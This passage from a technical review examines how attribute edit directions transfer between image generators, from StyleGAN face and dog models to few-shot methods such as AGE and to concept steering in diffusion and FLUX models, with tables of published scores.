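Generating good images of dogs requires only a small change to the face generator's convolutions. Adding offsets to the weights of a single block, at a resolution of 64×64, matched full training. Most of the convolutions can evidently be reused for dogs unchanged, which supports the idea that directions transfer because the two generators share components. For cars, a gap remained, with an FID of 38.2 against 20.9 for full training in a related measurement.

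### Hidden and forgotten channels

The pictures of successful edits don't reveal what share of the face model's controls survives. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues therefore counted StyleSpace channels. For many generated images, they determined which region of the picture a channel affects most, using a segmentation network that outlines eyes, hair, ears and so on. A channel counted as localised if the same region came first in more than 75% of the images. The face model had 260 such channels across eight regions. The table gives the number that were also localised in another model, as totals over all regions:

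| Other model | Shared channels, out of 260 |
|---|---|
| Portraits, fine-tuned from faces | 96 |
| Dogs, fine-tuned from faces | 33 |
| Faces, fine-tuned from the dog model | 120 |
| Faces, trained separately | 22 |

Of the 260 channels, 164 no longer met the criterion in the portrait model. But the other 96 all affect the same region in both models, which is good evidence that fine-tuning on portraits preserves the function of individual channels.

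The total for dogs is not far above the 22 channels that two unrelated face models share, but the pattern is very different. The channels shared by the unrelated models occur in ones and twos, and several connect unrelated regions, such as hair in one model and eyes in the other. The dog model's shared channels fall into a few plausible groups. For example, 13 channels for human hair control the dog's ears, and 4 for clothing control its torso.

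Of the 41 channels that control human ears, only 2 keep a similar role in the dog model. To test whether training on dogs had erased the other 39, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues trained the dog model on human faces again. In the retrained model, 20 of the 41 channels controlled human ears again. A model that learned to draw ears from scratch would not be expected to use the same channels, as the comparison with the separately trained face model shows, so the information must have survived in the dog model without a visible effect.

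The result was the same when a face model was retrained on churches and then on faces again. A random input that gave a certain face in the original model gave a church with barely any visible resemblance to it, and then, after the retraining on faces, a face with very similar attributes and identity to the first. The channels for smiling, gaze and blond hair also controlled those attributes again. The lipstick channel now made the whole face slightly pink.

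A likely reason is that GAN training changes a weight only if the change affects the pictures. If a channel for lipstick has become inactive in the dog model, the weights that depend on it should stay mostly unchanged. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues did not test this explanation. An inactive control is no more useful for editing dogs than a lost one, but a failed edit doesn't mean that the generator has lost the attribute.

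The channel count is a limited measure of transfer. It records only where a channel acts, so a channel that lengthened hair before fine-tuning and darkens it afterward would still count as shared. The count leaves out attributes that affect the whole picture, and it does not directly measure the transfer of SVM directions, which combine many channels and can keep working when some of them fail.

It may also make separately trained models look more different than they are. The count compares channel 40 with channel 40, but two models could represent the same attributes with different combinations of coordinates. Suppose the codes of two face models are related by

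w′ = Mw + m

where M is a matrix and m a constant vector. An edit αn in the first model then corresponds to αMn in the second. For a parent and child, M is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the old direction works as it is. For unrelated models, one has to fit M first, as Asperti and Tonelli did for pairs of face models.

Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, extended this approach to five generators of different designs, all trained on celebrity photographs. They fitted linear classifiers for facial attributes in one model's latent space, mapped another model's codes into that space, and checked whether the classifiers' predictions stayed the same. Predictions agreed best for attributes related to gender. But when codes came from the diffusion model or the simplest autoencoder, the reconstructed faces were barely better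 than those from a baseline that assigned codes at random. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that such maps could move edit directions between models, but they didn't edit pictures this way, and their models generate only human faces.

### The same place in the picture

Many of these results might have a less interesting explanation, which Wu, Nitzan and colleagues call locality bias. A channel may simply control a certain part of the picture, whatever is there. Photographs in the human and dog datasets show the face at roughly the same position, and dog ears appear about where human hair does. A channel that extends things at the sides of the head would therefore lengthen hair in the human model and ears in the dog model.

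They tested it by moving the faces. Starting from a face model that produces pictures of 256×256 pixels, they trained three children on the same photographs, which they had shifted 60 pixels to the right, shifted 60 pixels down, or turned upside down. Then they tried five channels from the parent:

| Channel in the parent | Shifted right | Shifted down | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe | works | works | fails |
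| Smile | works | works | fails |
| Gaze | works | works | works |
| Blond hair | works | works | works |
| Lipstick | works | fails | fails |

The channels kept their function in 11 of 15 cases, and the researchers conclude that locality can't explain all of the transfer. That seems right, because a shift of 60 pixels is almost a quarter of the picture's width, and a channel tied to a fixed position would have missed the mouth.

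The upside-down faces support locality more than the total suggests. Only two of the five channels, those for eyes and hair colour, kept their effect, and neither is strong evidence against locality. Eyes are close to the middle of these photographs, so turning the picture over hardly moves them. Hair colour affects a large area and depends less on exact position. The smile channel began to control a receding hairline, which fits locality because the forehead of an upside-down face is about where the mouth used to be.

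Both explanations probably contribute. In the shifted pictures, a channel followed the facial feature to its new position. When the feature moved to where the network could not easily adapt it, at least one channel stayed in place and took on a new function. More distant targets, such as churches and bedrooms, contain no eyes or mouths to follow, so the darker church and the extra trees could be cases of a control acting on whatever now occupies its part of the picture, though nobody has tested that.

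The experiment tested single channels rather than SVM directions. This objection applies less to pose than to lipstick, because turning a head changes the whole layout of the picture. Still, the test doesn't rule out that a pose direction turns churches only because it moves coarse features sideways.

### Measuring dogs with a separator fitted on faces

A shared latent space can also serve to label photographs. Nitzan and colleagues had shown that a face's distance from an SVM pose boundary predicts the angle of the head. *StyleAlign* applies the same formula to animals, without any animal pictures labelled with an angle. The procedure has four steps:

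1. In the face model, compute the distances of many faces from the pose boundary, using the first four layers, which control pose.
2. Fit a regression that converts these distances into the yaw of the head in degrees.
3. Use an encoder for the dog model to find a latent code for a photograph of a dog.
4. Compute the distances of this code from the human pose boundary and put them into the human regression.

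Wu, Nitzan and colleagues grouped photographs of dogs by estimated yaw, from −30° to 30°, and showed randomly chosen examples from each group. The dogs' heads turn steadily from one side to the other across the groups, and most of the estimates look close to the true angles. Cats, grouped from −20° to 20°, gave similar results. The researchers judged the angles by eye, so these pictures don't give an average error in degrees.

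Random selection makes this better evidence than a few successful edits, because failures would have been visible. The result is also more specific, since an edit works if a step turns the dog's head by any reasonable amount, whereas here even the scale that converts distance into degrees appears to carry over from people to dogs. However, the test uses the separator only for measurement. It shows where photographs of left-facing and right-facing dogs lie in latent space, but not whether moving a code along the direction produces a clean edit.

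A classifier of human hair, fitted on the codes of faces, can also sort dogs without any dog labels, but the attribute may correspond to something different in dogs. Because hair length became ear length, a dog on the "long hair" side of the boundary should have long ears, but not necessarily long fur. The method also does not detect when an attribute has no counterpart, so a separator for lipstick still assigns every dog a meaningless distance.

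### Which edits survive at greater distances

Alanov and colleagues later tried a wider range of attribute edits on fine-tuned generators. In one case, they produced faces in new styles by adding a vector Δs, without changing the generator's weights. They edited these faces with InterFaceGAN's directions for yaw, age and gender, and with StyleSpace channels for black hair, smiling and lipstick. All of these edits still work in the published pictures.

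For child generators with retrained weights, the researchers replaced the SVM directions with StyleFlow, a neural network that computes a separate edit for each starting code. These results are therefore more about whether attributes survive fine-tuning than whether one fixed vector does. On cartoon faces, edits of hair colour, hair length, age, gender and yaw all worked. On less similar images, which included painted portraits, Japanese woodblock prints, cats and dogs, the smile control became much weaker in some models and the lipstick control stopped working. For cats and dogs, the researchers show only the edits that worked, so one can't calculate a success rate.

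Most of the edits failed on the woodblock prints, including in the model with fully retrained weights. This is the most surprising case because the prints depict human faces, while several of the face model's controls work even on dogs. So biological similarity is a poor predictor of transfer. The edits may have failed because the faces in these prints follow strict conventions and vary little in expression or apparent age, in which case no direction could have much effect. Fitting new separators on the prints would test this, but Alanov and colleagues did not do so.

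Alanov and colleagues tested whether it matters which weights the child's training may change. Fully retrained generators and those with only a few retrained parts responded almost identically to the edits. They conclude that success depends mostly on the target images. This is somewhat unexpected if shared weights are the reason for transfer, because a child that keeps more of the parent's weights should keep more of its directions. Perhaps even full retraining preserves enough of the parent's structure that freezing weights adds little.

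Alanov and colleagues also transferred styles. They learned a vector Δs that gives human faces the look of a Pixar film or a sketch, then added it to the style values of generators fine-tuned on dogs, cats and churches. The dogs took on the new style and kept their pose and shape. The researchers call the results successful for moderately similar domains and "reasonable" for dissimilar ones. They found these vectors by optimising with CLIP, without a linear classifier, and the evidence is again example pictures. Style may transfer more easily than lipstick or a beard because it changes colours and outlines, which any picture has, and doesn't depend on a feature such as lips.

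## Separating class from attribute to generate classes seen only a few times

Fine-tuning a face generator on dogs takes thousands of dog pictures. Few-shot image generation tries to produce varied pictures of a new class from only one or a few, usually to give an image classifier more training examples. If attribute directions work on every class, this can be done simply by finding the latent code of an available picture and applying edits learned on other classes, such as opening the mouth or turning the head. *Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called AGE based on this idea. AGE assumes that the direction for an attribute is the same in all classes, so its results also test whether directions transfer.

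AGE needs only the class of each training picture. It doesn't use a linear separator, which would need many pictures labeled for every attribute, for example as "mouth open" or "mouth closed". Ding and colleagues consider such labels unrealistic for a generator that covers many classes.

### How AGE splits a code

The generator is a single StyleGAN2 trained on all the seen classes, and the unseen classes contribute no pictures to it. An encoder turns each training picture x_i into a code w_i in W+, which consists of 18 vectors of 512 numbers. AGE averages the codes of each class c and treats the mean, w̄_c, as the identity of the class. Subtracting the mean, as one would before fitting a separator on pooled classes, leaves the variation within the class:

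w_i = w̄_c + Δw_i

AGE then approximates every Δw_i with the same 100 directions, which form a dictionary A:

Δw_i ≈ An_i

The coefficients n_i are the amounts of each direction, and a small neural network computes them from Δw_i. Training adjusts this network and the dictionary to lower L = L_rec + λ₁L_orth + λ₂L_sparse, where

- L_rec = ‖G(w̄_c + An_i) − x_i‖ is the difference between the original picture and the one rebuilt from the class mean and the dictionary.
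- L_sparse = ‖σ(θ₀n_i − θ₁)‖₁ roughly counts the large positive coefficients, because the sigmoid σ turns each coefficient into a number between 0 and 1. It favours explaining a picture with a few directions, which are then more likely to have a recognisable meaning.
- L_orth = ‖BᵀA‖² is the sum of the squared dot products between the directions and the class means, which are the columns of B. It pushes the directions to be perpendicular to the class means, and therefore also to the differences between them.

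The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties. If L_orth reached zero, an edit could not change which seen class has the nearest mean. A code w is nearer to the mean m₁ than to m₂ when w·(m₁ − m₂) exceeds a fixed threshold, and a step perpendicular to m₁ − m₂ leaves that dot product unchanged.

To generate pictures of a new class, AGE keeps the directions with the largest average coefficients in the seen classes. It fits a normal distribution to the coefficients, draws a random set ñ from it and generates

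G(w + αA_f ñ)

Here w is the code of the new picture, A_f is the reduced dictionary and α sets the strength of the edit. The step αA_f ñ is a vector that doesn't depend on the class. In the published examples, one such vector opens the mouths of animals from four classes and another turns their heads to the right.

Ding and colleagues also tried SeFa, whose leading directions turned a dog into a tiger and changed the shape of petals. SeFa looks for the directions that cause the largest changes, and in a generator trained on many classes these often change the class.

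### Results on unseen classes

The tests use three datasets. Animal Faces has 119 seen and 30 unseen classes, and Flowers has 85 and 17. In VGGFaces each class is a person, with 1,802 seen and 572 unseen. The table compares AGE with two of the best earlier methods. LoFGAN blends features from three pictures of the new class, while DeltaGAN learns transformations between pairs of pictures from the same class. A lower FID again means better pictures. LPIPS measures how visibly the generated pictures differ from one another, so a higher value means more variety.

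| Method | Pictures needed | Flowers FID | Flowers LPIPS | Animals FID | Animals LPIPS | People FID | People LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFGAN | 3 | 79.33 | 0.386 | 112.81 | 0.496 | 20.31 | 0.287 |
| DeltaGAN | 1 | 109.78 | 0.391 | 89.81 | 0.442 | 80.12 | 0.315 |
| AGE | 1 | 45.96 | 0.431 | 28.04 | 0.558 | 34.86 | 0.329 |

AGE scores far better on animals and flowers, but LoFGAN has a better FID on people. The scores for people also depend on the number of test classes. AGE's FID falls from 78.83 with two people to 41.07 with 50 and 34.86 with all 572. DeltaGAN's test used 96 people, which explains only a small part of its deficit.

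A classifier provides a more direct test of whether the generated pictures still belong to the right class. Ding and colleagues trained one on 15 real pictures of each unseen animal, with or without 75 generated ones, and tested it on 100 others per class:

| Added pictures | Accuracy (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | – | – |
| AGE, α = 0.3 | 69.8 | 31.79 | 0.543 |
| AGE, α = 1 | 71.4 | 38.18 | 0.561 |
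| AGE, α = 2 | 66.1 | 63.99 | 0.581 |
| Raw differences from seen classes | 70.8 | 54.66 | 0.610 |

AGE improves accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points, but at α = 2 it does worse than adding nothing. The last row is a control in which the researchers took Δw from randomly chosen pictures of seen classes and added it to the new code without using a dictionary. Many of the resulting pictures were badly distorted or showed a different class, yet accuracy still rose by 3.5 points. With 3,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so AGE's 0.6-point lead over this control could be chance. The dictionary clearly improves the pictures, but most of the benefit to the classifier seems to come from adding variation from other classes, with or without the dictionary.

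The control also has the highest LPIPS in the table, because distorted pictures and pictures of the wrong class differ from one another too. A high LPIPS is therefore good evidence of useful variety only if something else shows that the pictures still belong to the right class.

### Edits that change the class

Dropping L_orth reduced the classifier's accuracy from 71.4% to 69.8% and made the edited pictures change class more often. The penalty appears to help, but it can't guarantee that an edit will preserve every class. It uses only the means of seen classes, and a new class may differ from them in other directions. It also relies on geometry in W+, and Shen and colleagues found that perpendicular directions in W can still affect each other's attributes.

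A more basic problem is that the same attribute can vary within one class and distinguish others. Ding and colleagues give the example of petal number, which varies within most kinds of flower but is fixed in some. Reconstructing the pictures requires a direction for petal number, while L_orth discourages any direction that separates the class means. Training has to balance these two aims, and if the direction stays in the dictionary, AGE may apply it to a flower whose petal number never varies and produce a realistic image of the wrong kind of flower.

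For people, the penalty may be impossible to satisfy exactly. The shape of the dictionary suggests that the penalty applies to each layer separately. If so, each layer's part of a direction has only 512 numbers, and 1,802 class means will generally span all 512 dimensions, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of the means.

The encoder causes other failures. It drops class features from some flowers before any edit, and it removes all the glasses in VGGFaces, so the dictionary can't learn a direction for glasses. Unusual poses also cause failures, because AGE draws its edits from the statistics of the whole training set. A typical edit can ruin a picture of a dog seen from the side.

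SAGE (Stable Attribute Group Editing), the 2023 successor to AGE, addresses the changes of class. When several pictures of the new class are available, it uses all of them, along with the means of the seen classes, to estimate the new class's centre. It also chooses edits from seen classes that resemble the new one, so the edits for a new breed of dog would come mainly from other dogs. SAGE therefore drops AGE's assumption that every direction suits every class.

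Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TAGE*, focus on pictures in which AGE loses an eye or a nose. They suspect that unseen classes often get ambiguous codes, which lead to faulty edits. TAGE therefore builds edits from a fixed codebook of 10,000 vectors learned on the seen classes. Replacing each part of an edit with the nearest codebook vector gave clean but repetitive pictures, so a transformer network instead predicts which vectors to use, guided by words describing features such as colour and shape. Because the predicted edit can depend on these words and on the combination of parts, TAGE is less direct evidence about fixed linear directions.

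The published scores for the two successors are:

| Method | Flowers FID | Flowers LPIPS | Animals FID | Animals LPIPS | People FID | People LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE, original figures | 45.96 | 0.431 | 28.04 | 0.558 | 34.86 | 0.329 |
| SAGE | 43.52 | 0.439 | 27.43 | 0.545 | 34.97 | 0.323 |
| AGE, as reported with TAGE | 90.03 | 0.437 | 61.67 | 0.541 | 34.86 | 0.316 |
| TAGE | 79.21 | 0.440 | 70.13 | 0.558 | 34.78 | 0.302 |

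SAGE barely changes these scores, but they are a poor measure of its main aim, keeping the class unchanged. TAGE improves FID on flowers and makes it worse on animals. In a user study, 50 people preferred its pictures to AGE's, but they compared edits of only three starting pictures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TAGE still sometimes changes the class by altering a dog's colour or a flower's petal count.

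AGE's FID roughly doubled on flowers and animals when Zhang and colleagues tested it with a different split of seen and unseen classes, which they used because the original was unpublished. If the split is the main cause, how well the directions transfer depends heavily on which classes are held out, and results from a single split are weak evidence about new classes in general.

### Curved spaces and diffusion models

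Li, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Euclidean Space is Evil*, blame the flat latent space for the difficulty of separating class from attribute. Their method, HAE, keeps StyleGAN2 but maps its codes into hyperbolic space, which they represent as a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points x and y is

d(x, y) = arccosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

Distances become very large near the edge because the denominator shrinks there. A shortest path between two points near the edge bends towards the centre, and its midpoint is like their common ancestor in a family tree. The midpoint between two spaniels is a more generic spaniel, while the midpoint between a spaniel and a tiger is a vaguer animal nearer the centre. HAE learns this arrangement from class labels. To edit a picture, it moves the picture's code to a chosen distance from the centre, then towards a random code from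 a seen class at the same distance.

Edits mostly change pose and expression at distances above about 5 (the maximum is about 6.2), but they change the class below about 4. In a classification test on unseen animals, accuracy was 58.7% without generated pictures, 60.1% with edits at distance 6 and 54.1% with edits at distance 3. The gain is within the sampling error of a test with 35 pictures per class, but the loss is less likely to be due to chance. Li, Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the point where the class changes is hard to quantify, so users have to find a safe distance by trial and error.

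A version of HAE that used flat space had a slightly better FID on animals (25.27 against 26.33), but its images were less varied. The paper's title therefore overstates the case against flat space, at least for image quality.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *HypDAE*, replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. HypDAE feeds it a code computed from a picture instead of text, and edits that code in hyperbolic space. The researchers also trained a flat version, so one can roughly separate the effect of the generator from that of the geometry. The table gives the FID on unseen classes:

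| Dataset | HAE (GAN, hyperbolic) | HypDAE (diffusion, flat) | HypDAE (diffusion, hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 50.10 | 25.06 | 23.96 |
| Animals | 26.33 | 20.72 | 14.31 |
| People | 35.93 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Birds | 21.85 | 8.40 | 7.64 |

Outside the animal dataset, nearly all of the improvement came with the change to a diffusion-based system, even in its flat version. The "unseen" classes are probably not new to the pretrained networks, which weakens the evidence of transfer. CLIP, which supplies the picture codes, could already pick the correct flower class from a list 78.6% of the time.

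Edits in HypDAE can also change the class. Li, Fan and colleagues compared each edited animal with its starting picture and with the picture that supplied the direction of the edit. They report that identity changes at distances below 4.5, but at 5.0 the edited animals were already slightly more similar to the picture that supplied the direction (72.9 on a CLIP similarity scale) than to the starting picture (72.2).

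By 2026, some work on this task had moved away from shared latent directions. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) describes diffusion models as better suited to generating variants of unseen classes, and lists poor faithfulness to the class among the weaknesses of GANs. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) finds that diffusion models represent broad categories reasonably well without fine-tuning. One of the methods it evaluates, Diff-Mix, puts an object of the target class against backgrounds from other classes, which adds variety with less need to alter the object.

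*EditTransfer++* (2026) describes a model that learns an edit from a visual demonstration and can apply it to another species without a written instruction. The published examples preserve the second animal's identity and structure, but they are selected pictures, with no success rate given for edits between species.

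## Linear directions in diffusion and text-to-image models

HypDAE computes a code from a picture because Stable Diffusion has no equivalent of StyleGAN's w, and so no obvious place to add an attribute direction. For a 1024×1024 picture, Stable Diffusion XL draws 65,536 random numbers, compared with 512 in StyleGAN, and then runs the same network dozens of times, with different internal features at each step. In *Kontinuous Kontext*, Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) cite the lack of a compact latent space as one reason latent directions are hard to extend to diffusion models.

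Researchers have therefore added vectors in other places: the network's internal features, the encoded prompt, and the tokens that represent a particular person's face.

### The U-Net bottleneck

Earlier diffusion models mostly removed noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture to a small grid of features and then expands it again. The features at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, are the closest thing these models have to a compact code, and researchers call their space h-space. One can fit a linear separator to these features much as one would to a GAN's latent codes. The features change between denoising steps, so one also has to choose a step or fit a separate direction for each.

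Boundary Diffusion (2023) took its edit directions from SVM normals, as InterFaceGAN had done. Reviewing earlier work in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit it with editing without training the generator, but criticise its lack of fine, continuous control. They also write that edits in the bottleneck often suffer from entanglement, but give no measurements for either criticism. H-space is tied to the U-Net. FLUX.1 and other transformer-based models have no such bottleneck, so directions found there can't be transferred directly to them.

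### Directions in the prompt

A text-to-image model first passes the prompt through a text encoder, which returns one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). In CLIP's text encoder, each vector depends on the words before it. The vector for "person" in "an old person" therefore already contains information about age, and a subtraction gives an age direction:

Δ = E("an old person")[person] − E("a young person")[person]

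Here E(…)[person] is the vector at the position of "person". Averaging Δ over many pairs of prompts makes it more reliable. To age only the man in "a man and a woman on a sofa", one adds αΔ only to the vector for "man". The woman may still age slightly, because the model has learned correlations between the people in a picture. The subtraction works only for attributes that can be expressed before the noun, since words after the noun don't affect its vector.

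Plain differences also have side effects. In Stable Diffusion XL, a direction for the price of a vehicle sometimes turned the car to face the other way. Training the direction reduces such effects. Starting from the same noisy picture, the model predicts the finished picture for a neutral prompt (x₀), for "old" (x₊) and for "young" (x₋). Training then adjusts Δ until adding αΔ to the noun's vector reproduces

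x₀ + α(x₊ − x₋)

for random values of α. The model's weights stay fixed, and the method needs neither labelled pictures nor a linear classifier.

Directions trained on "man", "woman" and "person" also worked on the held-out nouns "child", "doctor", "barista" and "firefighter", and on the names "John" and "Jane". The evidence for this transfer consists of example pictures. All of these words refer to people, so it remains open whether the age direction would also age a dog or a car.

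Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid training a new direction for every attribute. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Their training set had 52,000 prompts about faces, covering 52 attributes. For a vector x from a middle layer of the text encoder, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

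x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest of the remaining values. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x. To add an attribute, one encodes its name to get z_A and replaces x with

x + λW_dec z_A

The added vector depends on the attribute's name and the strength λ, but not on the image. It is a linear direction obtained without a classifier and built from parts that many attributes share.

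The table compares this method with the trained word directions and with Concept Sliders, which train a small set of extra weights for each attribute. A vision-language model scored the edits, and a face-recognition network measured how well they preserved identity. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Old: edit | Old: identity | Smile: edit | Smile: identity | Makeup: edit | Makeup: identity |
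|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 3.79 | 0.43 | 4.14 | 0.50 | 4.54 | 0.65 |
| Trained word directions | 4.04 | 0.60 | 4.40 | 0.70 | 4.27 | 0.60 |
| All-in-One Slider | 4.05 | 0.72 | 4.26 | 0.64 | 4.29 | 0.74 |

No method is best across all single-attribute edits. The shared dictionary helps more when an edit combines two attributes, and it had the highest edit score for all three pairs tested. Ye and colleagues also report "zero-shot" control of attributes missing from the training prompts, such as a resemblance to Einstein. The subjects are still human faces, so this does not test whether a familiar attribute transfers to a new class. To control photographic styles such as black-and-white, Ye and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a separate set of 40 styles.

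### An SVM on identity tokens

The recent work closest to InterFaceGAN is *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026), which is also about faces. In a personalised text-to-image model, the user supplies a photograph of someone, and an encoder turns it into a fixed number of vectors called identity tokens. The generator uses these tokens and the prompt to draw that person in the requested scene. Like InterFaceGAN's latent code, the tokens are fairly compact, but they represent a person rather than a whole picture. Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues looked for attribute directions in these tokens, using two existing encoders for FLUX.1-dev.

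They encoded the 202,599 labelled photographs in CelebA and joined each person's tokens into one long vector z. For each attribute they computed two directions: the difference of means and the unit normal v of a linear SVM trained on equal numbers of people with and without the attribute.

An edit can use all the tokens or only some. To find the tokens for lips, Garibi and colleagues pasted another person's lips onto a photograph, encoded both versions, and noted the 20 tokens that changed most. They repeated this for five to ten pairs and kept the tokens that came up most often. Freckles and skin tone cover too much of the face for this method, so for those attributes they trained a separate SVM on each token and kept every token whose SVM predicted the attribute with at least 70% accuracy.

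InterFaceGAN adds αn to the code and leaves it there. Garibi and colleagues instead measure the code from the average z̄ of all the photographs, take the step, and then restore the original distance from the average:

e = (z − z̄) + αv

z′ = z̄ + e · ‖z − z̄‖/‖e‖

If a face lies at distance r from the average, perpendicular to v, its coordinate along v after the edit is αr/√(r² + α²). A step of α = r gives 0.71r, and no step gives more than r. This keeps the code from drifting far outside the range of ordinary faces, which was a problem with long moves in PGGAN. But the edit also shrinks everything else distinctive about the face. At α = r, the face's original offset from the average is reduced to 71% of its length. With a very large α, all faces that started at distance r end up near z̄ + rv, so different people can still converge on one extreme face.

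Garibi and colleagues compared the two directions by eye. The SVM normal seemed better for subtle attributes such as rosy cheeks, and the difference of means seemed better for large changes such as baldness or a beard. They suggest that the SVM can separate bald people from others using a few very informative dimensions, so its normal leaves out other visual features of baldness. The results may also depend on the SVM's regularization parameter C, which they left at the software's default, because the normal approaches the difference of means as C becomes small.

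For a measured comparison they edited 20 faces and drew each edited person in 13 scenes. These are the scores for five common edits, such as adding a beard or glasses:

| Method | Same person across scenes | Edit carried out | Scene matches prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseControl | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Weights2Weights | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FLUX Kontext, edit and scene together | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
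| FLUX Kontext, edit first | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Identity tokens, Omni-ID encoder | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Identity tokens, PuLID encoder | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

PreciseControl and Weights2Weights also edit a stored identity, while FLUX Kontext is a general image editor that follows written instructions. Editing identity tokens clearly beats the first two. It makes the edit about as well as FLUX Kontext and follows the prompt better. In 250 pairwise judgements, people preferred editing identity tokens overall 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the competing method. The scores don't separate SVM normals from differences of means.

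The 13 scenes include a Renaissance-style oil painting and a knight in armour, so a direction fitted on photographs has to work in other styles too. This doesn't require a fine-tuned child generator, because the edit happens before the model generates the image. But the scores combine all the scenes, and every subject is human.

### Averaged differences in a flow transformer

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) moved the edit inside the generator. FLUX.1 is a transformer that handles the text and the picture as two sets of tokens. In its first 19 blocks, the two sets have separate streams, which exchange information through attention. SHIFT changes the text stream after each of these blocks, mainly to keep an unwanted concept out of the picture.

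To find a direction, the researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". For pair k and token position j, let X⁺ and X⁻ be the internal vectors with and without the concept. The direction at position j is the average difference

Δ_j = (1/n) Σ_k (X⁺_kj − X⁻_kj)

scaled to length 1, which gives v_j. During generation, SHIFT replaces each X_j with X_j − αv_j and rescales the result to the original length of X_j. A plus sign adds the concept instead. For nudity, the researchers combined 15 descriptions of people with 9 contexts to get 135 pairs. For an object such as the cartoon dog Snoopy they used 20. Both groups contain the same base prompts, so a difference of means largely cancels the subject, much as balanced sampling did for faces in PGGAN.

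SHIFT does include a linear SVM, but only to set the strength:

α = γηc

The user chooses γ. The factor c measures how similar the prompt is to the concept's name, up to a limit, and η grows with the SVM's confidence that the concept is present.

Konovalova and colleagues tested whether a diffusion-like model needs a different direction at every step, using Snoopy as the example and a CLIP score to measure how well the pictures match the name. The score was 28.0 without steering. It fell to 18.7 with a separate vector for each of the four steps, and to the same value with the first step's vector used throughout. Steering only the first two steps gave 18.8, but steering only the last two gave 26.5. The text stream evidently has most of its influence early on, so a single vector is enough for this purpose, even though the model has no single latent code.

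On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering and 105 with it. The best competing method, which retrains part of the model, left 342. Smaller attributes were harder to remove: at the highest strength tested, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93% to 52%, with hats from 90% to 48%, and with smiles from 72% to 47%. The rest of the picture also changed considerably at that strength, so this method edits glasses much less precisely than InterFaceGAN does.

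Konovalova and colleagues also tried SVM normals as directions, which makes theirs one of the few direct comparisons in a current model. They ran it in a variant of SHIFT that steers the output of the attention layers:

| Direction | Snoopy score (lower means better removal) | Dog score (should stay at 25.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28.3 | 25.1 |
| Average difference, separate for each token | 15.9 | 24.8 |
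| Average difference, same for all tokens | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| SVM normal, same for all tokens | 23.9 | 25.1 |

The SVM normal removed Snoopy least well. However, the researchers trained the SVM on vectors averaged over all tokens, so the fair comparison is with the third row, where the gap is only 1.1 points. Most of the loss comes from using one vector for every token. SVMs trained after each block perfectly separated held-out prompts with Snoopy from those without it, so a classifier's accuracy is again a poor guide to the quality of an edit.

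There is good evidence that these directions generalise to new wording. The steering prompts and the test prompts don't overlap, and only 72 of the 4,703 test prompts refer to nudity. In FLUX.1-dev, detections still fell by an estimated 73% on the other prompts. A direction found with the phrase "Snoopy" also worked on "Charlie Brown's dog", lowering the score from 24.6 to 17.0. The evidence that the directions generalise to new subjects is weaker, because all 135 pairs for nudity describe people and the results aren't broken down by subject.

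The directions also transfer between related models. Steering FLUX.1-dev with nudity vectors from the distilled FLUX.1-schnell left 156 detections, compared with 152 using its own vectors and 605 without steering. The two models' nudity directions have an average cosine of 0.71. StyleAlign similarly found that a direction from a parent generator still works in its child.

High cosines are less desirable between directions for different concepts. The directions for six kinds of inappropriate content have an average cosine of 0.89, so suppressing one should partly suppress the others. FLUX.1 may represent these kinds of content similarly, but the high cosines could also come from the procedure. All six use the same base prompts with a word or phrase added at the end, so part of each direction may be the effect of adding any text there.

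### From text to pictures and back

A stricter test is to find a direction without using any pictures. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three autoregressive models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, that each produce text and pictures with the same weights.

For each of eight concepts, the researchers collected 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of pictures. They made each picture pair by editing one starting picture in two opposite ways. The direction v at each layer is again an average difference over the pairs, with no classifier. They represented a sentence by the internal vector of its last word and a picture by the average vector over all its image tokens. They then added αv to every token the model generated, either in the medium v came from or in the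 other one.

Another AI model compared each steered output with the unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. Its agreement with human raters was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62). Averaging its success rate over a range of strengths gives one number per direction. "Recovery" is this number for the borrowed direction, divided by the number for the direction found in the target medium. The table shows averages over the three models and three ranges of layers:

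| Concept | Text direction used on pictures | Picture direction used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old or young | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
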